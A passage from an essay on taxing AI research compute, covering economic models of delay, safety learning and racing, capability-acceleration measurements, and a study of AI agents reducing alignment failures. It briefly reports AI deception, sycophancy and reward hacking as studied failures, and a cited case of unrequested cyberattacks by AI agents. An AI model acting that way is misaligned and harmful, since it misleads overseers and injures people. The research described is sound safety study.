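| 100% | 4.1 months | 30% | 66% | 41% | 29% |
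| 550% | 12 months | 47% | 47% | 30% | 8% |

In both rows, spending the revenue on safety research reduces risk more than the delay does, and by a wide margin at the lower rate. A government that taxed research compute and spent the revenue on something else would give up most of the possible benefit.

These results are probably too favourable to spending. They assume that safety researchers could immediately make good use of six to nine times as much compute, with no worse than the usual diminishing returns, and that safety work does not advance capability. If each unit of safety compute advanced capability a fifth as much as a unit of research compute, a case Gan considers, the 100 percent tax would cause a delay of 2.9 months instead of 4.1.

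### Compute from customers or from research

If a government taxes research compute and spends the revenue on safety, compute moves from capability research to safety. The government could instead take the compute from customers, for example by taxing AI services and spending the revenue the same way. Gan compares these two sources of compute for a single regulated developer.

Taking the compute from capability research delays every capability level, whereas taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety research more time but also lengthens exposure to each dangerous system along the way.

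Gan makes the comparison at an allocation where safety already has 14.8 percent of compute. Moving one more percentage point into safety lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.033 through faster learning, wherever the point comes from. If it comes from research, the resulting delay lowers hazard by another 0.010 by giving all safety learning more time, but raises it by 0.002 through longer exposure. The total reduction is 25 percent larger than from faster learning alone.

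Customers lose services whether the compute is taken from them or from capability research. Gan measures the loss with an index of services that grows with the square root of the compute customers use and of the quality of the models. Taking a percentage point of compute directly from customers removes about 1.3 percent of the services they would receive during the takeoff period at full speed. Taking it from capability research removes 2.1 percent, because customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends, which could raise their share to 95 percent. Taking compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard, but customers lose 68 percent more services, so taking it from customers sacrifices fewer services for the same reduction in hazard.

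### Safety first, with no delay

Gan then limits the total loss to 11.5 percent of the takeoff period's services, or about two months' worth. Spending this at a constant rate supports the 14.8 percent safety share and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of it early lowers the probability to 51 percent, still without delaying any capability.

The best schedule Gan found starts by putting more than a third of compute into safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability index, around month 15. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger ahead. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when there is less of it and the models are not as good.

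Slowing capability research as well improves on this by only 0.002 percentage points if customers can use all the compute that research frees at the end, and by only 0.9 points if they can use none of it. Reaching 51 percent by delay alone would take a tax of a little over 400 percent, which would cause about ten months of delay. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, early safety spending lowers it to 14 percent, and the choice between the two sources does not change.

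The schedules are the best of those Gan tested, so better ones may exist. The results also depend on the fitted safety yield, which may be too high.

### What makes research the cheaper source

Taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from research only if customers get much more compute when the takeoff period ends. In the main case, a regulator should take some of the safety compute from research too if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of compute after that period.

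Customers' share of compute could easily stay at 45 percent. Anthropic has warned investors that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and chips set up for training might be hard to use for serving customers. If the share did stay there, a delay would deprive customers of better models but leave their compute unchanged. Taking a percentage point of compute from research would then hurt them slightly less than taking it from them directly, and would still remove more hazard.

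The dividing line depends on several other assumptions. In the table, research is the cheaper source at any figure of 95 percent or more, even if customers could use all the compute it frees.

| Change from the main case | Research is cheaper if customers' later share is below |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75% |
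| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 107% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |

A developer that devotes most of its compute to research loses little speed when it gives up one percentage point of compute. If research uses more than about 64 percent, delay deprives customers of so little that some of the compute given up should always come from research. When most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, researchers learn little from extra chips, but a delay gives them more time for all of their learning. Each further unit of lost service also hurts customers more when they have already lost a great deal. If the limit on lost services rises to 69 percent, slowing research as well as cutting services lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 21 percent.

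The result reverses if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as the fitted value. The extra exposure during a delay then outweighs the extra learning, so a point taken from research removes less hazard than a point taken from customers.

How services are valued matters as much as any of these technical facts. If their value grew with the fourth root of compute and quality instead of the square root, the losses from taking more compute from customers would become large sooner, and taking it from research would sacrifice less value, however much of the freed compute customers could use. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI services responds to price suggest that value does grow more slowly than the square root, although demand may respond more over a longer period.

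### One company's accounts

Outsiders can partly check the research share, unlike most numbers in this comparison. Gan calculates from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO registration statement that at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Everything else therefore made up at least 62 percent in the first period and at least 73 percent in the second. The later figure is above the 64 percent dividing line, so on these accounts extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

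This evidence is only suggestive, because the 73 percent includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models as well as research. Other companies may also differ. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but about half in 2025.

Anthropic also says that customers have usually wanted more compute than it could supply. Gan infers that the company values using compute for research more than the revenue it could earn by selling it. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of competitors, which is worth much less to society than to the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does, though a month later the company announced its six-week delay.

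Safety work used only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development used 70 percent of all Anthropic's compute, safety had about 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in the calibration. The 6 percent estimate relies on rough labels for that week's computing jobs. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A government that paid for safety compute would need similar checks.

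### How much money would be worth spending

Gan takes a limit on lost services as given. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) instead asks how much of its income a society should give up. He starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

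In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that they face at the end of a period, ten years in the main case. At the best level of spending,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and δ is the risk of extinction. The elasticity η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes v about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious η of 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of income on safety.

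The full calculation gives a much larger answer, mainly because spending is assumed to be far more effective, with an η of about 0.28 at the best level of spending instead of 0.01. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9 percent of GDP, when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, when people also give some weight to future generations.

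None of these inputs is well known, so Jones also tries 10 million random combinations, with risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the combinations and zero in 33 percent, usually because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends on safety spending working, but it can hold at risks far below 75 percent and without any concern for future generations.

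Using a different approach, Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even with a very low estimate of the danger, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. Their comparison assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so the figure measures how much eliminating the risk would be worth and doesn't show how far that spending would reduce it.

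Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and use the revenue to fund safety research. He does not answer the question, but based on the paper's figures, such a tax could probably pay for only part of the best level of spending. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. The 100 percent tax would raise about $10 billion a year from Anthropic at its recent rate of spending, so ten companies of that size would provide only a third of the $300 billion.

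### When delay is the better purchase

In Jones's model, risk depends on total safety spending over the whole period, so spending 10 percent of GDP for five years reduces risk as much as spending 5 percent for ten. Delay helps only by allowing more years of spending, and a society that doesn't want to wait can always spend more each year instead.

Buying compute cannot speed up some safety work. Delay therefore becomes more valuable relative to buying chips as the share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute rises (it is half in Gan's calibration). Under the equations used for the first table, the delay from a 100 percent tax lowers risk more than the safety compute its revenue could buy if that share exceeds about 87 percent. For the 550 percent tax, the threshold is about 70 percent, because buying so much safety compute brings smaller returns.

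Even a fraction above those thresholds would not show that delay is better than direct funding, since money can also hire researchers, build test facilities and pay auditors. Delay is better only if most safety progress is limited by time rather than money, so that more chips or staff would not speed it up much.

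## Safety knowledge that comes from waiting and from use

A slowdown leaves more time for safety knowledge that grows month by month, as in Gan's basic scenario. It may also delay what researchers can learn only from stronger systems.

A simple formula separates the two sources. It is only an illustration, and none of the papers discussed here uses it:

S = a·t + b·F

S is the stock of safety knowledge and t is the number of months elapsed. F is the capability level, measured in months of full-speed progress, so untaxed developers reach F = 24 in month 24. The constant a is the amount researchers learn each month, however fast capability advances, and b is the amount they learn from each unit of capability gained.

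At full speed, knowledge at level F is aF + bF. If a tax slows every developer to a fraction m of full speed, they take F/m months to reach the same level, and knowledge at that level is aF/m + bF. The first term grows, but the second stays the same because developers learn the same things from the same systems, only later.

In the first section's example, the tax delays developer A from month 24 to month 36. The calculation here assumes that knowledge grows by 0.05 per month at full speed, on Gan's scale, where an increase of 0.69 halves the hazard. It also assumes that the hazards in that example already account for the knowledge A has at full speed, and that the danger is the same at every capability level. The table compares a large value of a with a small one.

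| | a = 0.04, b = 0.01 | a = 0.01, b = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge on arrival at full speed | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Knowledge on arrival with the tax | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| Cumulative hazard at full speed | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cumulative hazard with the tax | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 34% | 34% |
| Probability of catastrophe with the tax | 32% | 36% |

The two cases look identical until the tax begins, but the tax lowers risk in one and raises it in the other. The break-even value of a is about 0.023, so in this example the tax helps only if time alone produces nearly half of all safety knowledge. The sources of safety knowledge can also interact. In one variant of Gan's model, for example, safety research becomes more productive as capability rises.

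### Research that has to be done in sequence

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, gave an early argument for a large a. FAI stands for "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky expected the main obstacle to be a theory of how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals, which would need many insights, each building on the one before. People who only wanted a powerful AI could combine many separate pieces and make more use of computing power. He therefore expected economic growth to speed up dangerous AI more than it sped up alignment.

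Suppose that alignment takes ten insights in sequence and that each takes two years, however many people work on it. Building the AI takes 400 researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves. With 20 researchers, the AI is ready in 20 years, just as alignment is finished. With 40, it is ready in 10 years, when alignment is only half finished. Slowing the AI project would help by giving alignment more time, but hiring more alignment researchers would not speed alignment up.

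Yudkowsky said he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than one of 2035. He asked whether a conscientious person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He did not propose trying to slow it, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky.

Wei Dai, a commenter, offered a version of the argument that does not depend on sequence. Suppose dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no economic growth, dangerous AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, dangerous AI arrives in about 35. Either way, only 100 of the 2,000 units of work on Friendly AI are complete when it arrives. Slow growth helps in this example only because it leaves more years for something else to change the balance between the two kinds of work.

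Yudkowsky suggested that the effective altruism movement might make the extra years from a slowdown useful, because it was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter, owencb, replied that the movement's growth probably depends partly on economic growth. If the movement slowed as much as everything else, the extra years would bring no extra help.

That is the case where *a* is zero. A reader of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* likewise argued that if a slowdown of the whole economy leaves the proportions of different kinds of work unchanged, it only delays whichever outcome was coming.

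Katja Grace objected that Yudkowsky had the effect of growth backwards. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues that economic growth without a larger population lets each person do more in a lifetime. A researcher whose car drives itself has more hours to think, and gets further before a beginner has to take over. One person can then do in sequence work that would have needed several people, which should help the projects that are hardest to divide.

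Other readers questioned whether alignment is the more sequential of the two. One argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that would otherwise proceed step by step. Another thought that progress in chips was more likely to be limited by steps that had to happen in order, since the chip industry already had plenty of money and had probably used up the gains from adding people. Alignment research had very little money in 2013, so growth might have helped it more.

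Paul Christiano thought the argument depended on too many claims. He listed five, gave none more than an even chance, and put the probability that all five were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered that almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough steps and ignores the other ways it could happen. Christiano also expected growth to improve education and public decisions more than it sped up wars and accidents.

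Several of these objections apply less to a tax on research compute than to slower economic growth. Such a tax would not necessarily make alignment researchers less productive, which removes most of Grace's objection. It also would not affect education or most of the economy. It could still slow alignment work that needs the taxed compute.

The claim about sequence is harder to assess. Yudkowsky was thinking of a mathematical theory, but much current safety research consists of experiments on existing models, which many teams can run at once. AI systems also do some of this research themselves now, and may complete a chain of steps faster than people can. Both points suggest that a is smaller than Yudkowsky assumed. Laws and auditing practices still take time to develop, and adding compute does little to speed them up.

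### Finding out about harm as time passes

Economists have studied a different kind of safety knowledge, namely whether a new technology is harmful at all. This knowledge helps people decide whether to keep using the technology, whereas alignment research makes a dangerous system safer. Both kinds of knowledge make waiting more attractive if they accumulate as time passes.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a new technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how advanced the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

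People learn only from the passage of time. If the technology is harmful, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, however many sectors have adopted it, so each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. The probability μ that one is coming changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

which means that the odds, μ/(1 − μ), shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) after t years. In the main example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is 8.4 percent, and after 40 years it is 3.3 percent.

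The best policy in this model is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, adoption should take about 40 years, and by the paper's formula even the least dangerous sectors should wait about 18 years before starting.

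If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The first sectors should start sooner, after about 9 years, but the most dangerous ones should wait longer. Faster progress makes a future disaster worse. It also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

This result depends on the damage growing with the technology. In an online appendix to the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also model damage of a fixed size. Adoption should then be much quicker, and faster still when technology progresses faster. People who fear catastrophe from AI mostly expect more capable systems to be more dangerous, so the original assumption fits their view better.

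Firms left to themselves adopt too early, because they suffer only part of the damage. The government can correct this in each sector with a tax on using the technology before any disaster:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g)

Here η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and Q is how advanced the technology is. For each unit of Q, society suffers damage δ and the firm suffers γ. The discount rate is ρ, and g is the technology's rate of improvement. The tax therefore equals the expected damage that the firm ignores.

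The right tax eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than g, which is true in both versions of the example. Otherwise the technology becomes more dangerous faster than quiet years reassure people, and the tax has to keep rising. A takeoff lasting months looks much more like this case.

Taxing every sector at the same rate usually cannot produce the best outcome, because it delays adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt AI. Suppose AI on social media would cause 5 units of damage to society but only 1 to the platforms, while AI in medicine would cause 2 units to society and 1.5 to hospitals. Society would want medicine to adopt first, but under any equal tax social media adopts first, because the platforms would suffer less damage than hospitals.

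Acemoglu and Lensman show that an equal tax can work only if the sectors with more to lose privately also endanger society more. Otherwise, the government could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Combining this temporary ban with an equal tax generally works better than either alone.

This problem is smaller for a tax that slows a few developers of general-purpose AI, since the order in which sectors adopt their systems is a separate decision. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that all knowledge comes from time, so b is zero in their model. This is the assumption about learning most favourable to delay. They say they made it mostly for simplicity, and they leave for future work the possibility that early use helps people learn.

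### Finding out by using the technology

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers that possibility and often recommends the opposite. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of possible uses allowed, rising from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

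Suppose the planner thinks AI has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. If half of all possible uses go ahead and no harm appears, that probability falls to about 18 percent. Wider use would have produced stronger evidence, but also more damage if AI were harmful.

Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers discover harm at a fixed rate even if no one uses AI outside the laboratory. This is Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in a simpler setting. The table calculates Gans's payoffs using invented numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and the planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. Researchers have a 50 percent chance of discovering any harm in the laboratory.

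| Source of knowledge | Can the planner reverse adoption? | Best first-period use if the chance of harm is 30% | If it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | 59% | 46% |
| Laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come directly from the payoffs, because some of the conditions printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors.)

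Without learning, the planner uses AI fully when the chance of harm is below one in three and not at all when it is above. If use reveals harm and the planner can stop, the planner should try AI as long as the chance of harm is below about 49 percent. Above one in three, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good, but trying it shows whether it is safe to use later.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner has a reason to be cautious. An optimist then uses AI less than they would without learning, and a mild pessimist uses it more. Lab learning never gives a reason to use AI sooner, because the results arrive whether or not AI is used. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning gives the optimist a reason to wait.

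Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products that behave much the same in the laboratory as in ordinary life, such as drugs and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A short trial of an AI tutor might show that students lose motivation, but end before they find better ways to learn with it. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but have broad effects once millions use it.

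Gans mainly has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Society can suffer these harms and then correct them, which is how the planner in the model benefits from bad news. After an irreversible loss of control over AI, nobody could use what they had learned from it. Learning from use could reduce that risk only if smaller failures came first and resembled the large one closely enough to serve as a warning.

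Gans's argument also counts more against a tax on using AI than against one on capability research. Under the tax on developer A, customers would have each level of AI for 50 percent longer before the next one arrived. If safety knowledge grows with the months people spend using a system, that knowledge belongs in a, and slower development produces more of it at each level. Only what people learn from the arrival of a stronger system belongs in b. A tax on all compute would also reduce use, so some of this benefit would be lost.

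But the extra experience comes from running imperfect systems for longer, and a failure that teaches researchers something may also hurt people. This longer exposure is the state hazard that counted against the tax in the first section.

### When time and capability have to combine

The formula at the start of this section adds the two sources together, but some knowledge may need both. Suppose a side effect appears only after people have used a fairly advanced model for six months. A developer that stays with a weaker model for a year won't discover it, and neither will one that moves past the advanced model after three months.

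In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of speed limits, what a firm can know about safety depends on both the scale of its technology and the date, and a larger scale or a later date never reduces it. A firm that scales up early and a firm that waits at a smaller scale each know things that the other doesn't. Even if they shared all they knew, they might miss something that appears only when the scale is larger and the date is later.

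New evidence can also change the meaning of old evidence. A strange result from a small model may look harmless until a larger one shows what caused it. Many mathematical models of learning rule this out by assuming that the two sources give independent information, but Koh and Sanguanmoo do not need that assumption.

The firm cannot undo an increase in scale, so going slower has an option value. If the firm holds back and bad news arrives next year, it can stay at a safer level. If the news is good, it has lost a year of larger benefits.

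The regulator sets the adaptive limit described earlier at the speed at which it would scale the technology if it controlled the firm itself and had only its own information. As evidence comes in, it can raise this cap if the evidence is reassuring or lower it if the evidence is worrying. A fixed-rate tax doesn't change with the evidence, so it keeps slowing firms after the technology has proved safe and may not slow them enough after it has proved dangerous.

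A government could adjust a tax in the same way, but taxing progress below the limit could still make firms stop too soon.

When Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety research to the model, they assume that making a harmful technology safe gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology grows. For repairing harm, a month of waiting early on is then worth at least as much as a month later. Bostrom makes the opposite assumption, that safety research speeds up once researchers have the real system to study. A tax that causes most of its delay early looks better under Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption than under Bostrom's.

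Koh and Sanguanmoo's reading of recent history is closer to Gans's. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In June 2026, they judged that call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Three months later, Amodei cited unrequested cyberattacks by a swarm of AI agents as a reason to slow down.

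### Two states that could wait for knowledge

The planners in these models can wait without worrying about a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies two states that compete to deploy a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state below the top level has the same chance of moving up, whatever either state does.

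In each period, a state can wait or try to deploy the technology. With more knowledge, it can deploy a more powerful version, or a modest version more safely. A more powerful version improves the state's chance of winning but increases the risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger.

If both states waited for mastery, there would be no disaster. To see when they would wait, suppose both are at the middle level. Each state loses 1 in a disaster, and a state that loses the race loses a smaller amount, e, which measures the enmity between them. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing the race, so each expects a loss of e/2.

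Now suppose one state deploys a modest version that causes a disaster with probability d and ends the race, by victory or disaster, with probability p. Its expected loss is d + (1 − p)e/2. Waiting is at least as good when

pe ≤ 2d

With a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of ending the race, the states wait if e is at most 0.2, but each would rather deploy if e is 0.3. A safer modest version makes waiting harder to sustain, because a state risks less by deploying it.

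The same thing can happen with the most powerful version a state can build. In an example where one state leads and e is 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits as well. Safety research that cut the danger from 18 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk, because the state that is behind would deploy instead of waiting, much as the laboratories in Gan's model respond to better safety research by going faster.

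A uniform tax is hard to represent in this model because the same knowledge makes a state's technology both more powerful and safer. A tax that slowed gains in power would also slow gains in safety. If both states were waiting, the tax would delay mastery and the risk would stay at zero.

If the states were not waiting, the slowdown would do some harm. In one example, two states are at the middle level with e at 0.3, and the most powerful version is so dangerous that neither would deploy it. Both deploy the modest version in every period until one wins, masters the technology or causes a disaster. With a 25 percent chance of moving up each period, the overall probability of disaster under the model's rules is 8.7 percent. Halving the chance of moving up raises the probability of disaster to 9.3 percent, because the states make more attempts before either has mastered the technology.

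A slowdown would also make a state that is behind take longer to catch up. Stafford and colleagues find that this delay can raise or lower the danger. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the danger grows when it catches up. If enmity is high and its weaker technology could still win, it gambles while behind, and the danger falls when it catches up because it can then deploy the same capability more safely.

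In the paper, more enmity between the two states either raises risk or leaves it unchanged. A tax that slowed both states equally would give them more time to reduce their enmity, but would not reduce it by itself.

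## What is known about how fast safety and capability advance

No study has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, the rate of catastrophe. Gan's safety yield of 8.3 percent a month restates a judgment by forecasters, and Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the speed of their safety threshold, g. The reduction is hard to measure because no AI catastrophe has happened. An insurer can compare fires in houses with and without alarms, but nobody can make that comparison for alignment methods.

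Researchers have measured how quickly AI systems improve, how well they do certain kinds of safety research, whether some protections are weakening, and how long institutions take to start work. These measurements are in different units, so we can't divide one by another to get g, but they give some idea of which assumptions in the models are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### How fast capability is growing

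In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. For the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical value of p therefore rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

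The break may reflect OpenAI's recovery from a delay in pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used compute it already had. If so, the seven-fold figure compares an unusually slow period with a period of catching up. Since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, only about twice the earlier slope.

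Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, especially training models to reason. The code sample is also small, and a change in how models divide text into pieces may have distorted the comparison. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. But he considers loss an incomplete basis for limiting capability, partly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

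Broader capability indexes do not show the same break for OpenAI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice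 as Fast* (2026).

The interval does not capture all the uncertainty in that estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

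The cause of the speed-up matters more for the models than its exact size. METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now covers the METR assessment, offers a different explanation. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have reached the same improvement later.

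METR's view implies that research productivity, φ(F) in Gan's capability law, is rising with capability and will probably keep rising, whereas nostalgebraist's view implies that it rose once and may now stay level. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to nostalgebraist's view, since it dates an earlier acceleration to the months when developers adopted reasoning and reinforcement learning on a larger scale. One of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. Recent training has not emphasised those conditions.

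Another common measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this length is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its logarithm is therefore growing about 2.1 times as fast as before.

| Measure | Periods compared | Recent speed relative to earlier speed |
|---|---|---|
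| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 2022 to early 2026, and since | 7.1 |
| Anthropic's capability index | March 2024 to October 2025, and since | 1.9 |
| The same comparison with all developers' models | Same | 1.4 |
| Length of tasks completed | Before 2024, and recently | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's measure with five attempts and no tools | Before and after reasoning models | 1 |

Apart from loss, these measures suggest that capability progress has sped up by a factor of about two or less. Performance at real work may be improving more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October 2026. But a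 model can be far less useful than its benchmarks suggest and still be improving fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is becoming more difficult as models improve.

A tax delays AI by fewer months when progress is faster. The 100 percent tax that delays an 18-month takeoff period by 4.1 months would delay a 9-month one by only 2.7. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks continued acceleration depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed amount of compute. If it can, a tax on compute would slow progress less than Gan's law predicts.

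Faster capability growth also lowers g relative to the speed of the firms, unless safety speeds up as much. In the earlier threshold example with g = 0.3, suppose the firms move twice as fast while the threshold rises at its old rate. If the danger lasts until safety catches up, the probability of disaster rises from 69 to 76 percent, and a tax that halved the new speed would only bring it back to 69. If the danger ends on arrival, the probability falls from 30 to 19 percent because the race is over sooner.

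### Safety research done by AI

Safety research may be speeding up too, because AI systems can do some of it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

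For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, with access to the others' results. The score was how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance the method closed. If a model is honest 60 percent of the time and training raises this to 90 percent, the method has closed three quarters of the gap. Scores combined several benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability did not count.

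Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all cases they reduced the failures in simulated conversations with difficult users. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human ideas.

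The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which tends to exaggerate their performance because the best scores can be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence about how to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining methods that the agents find.

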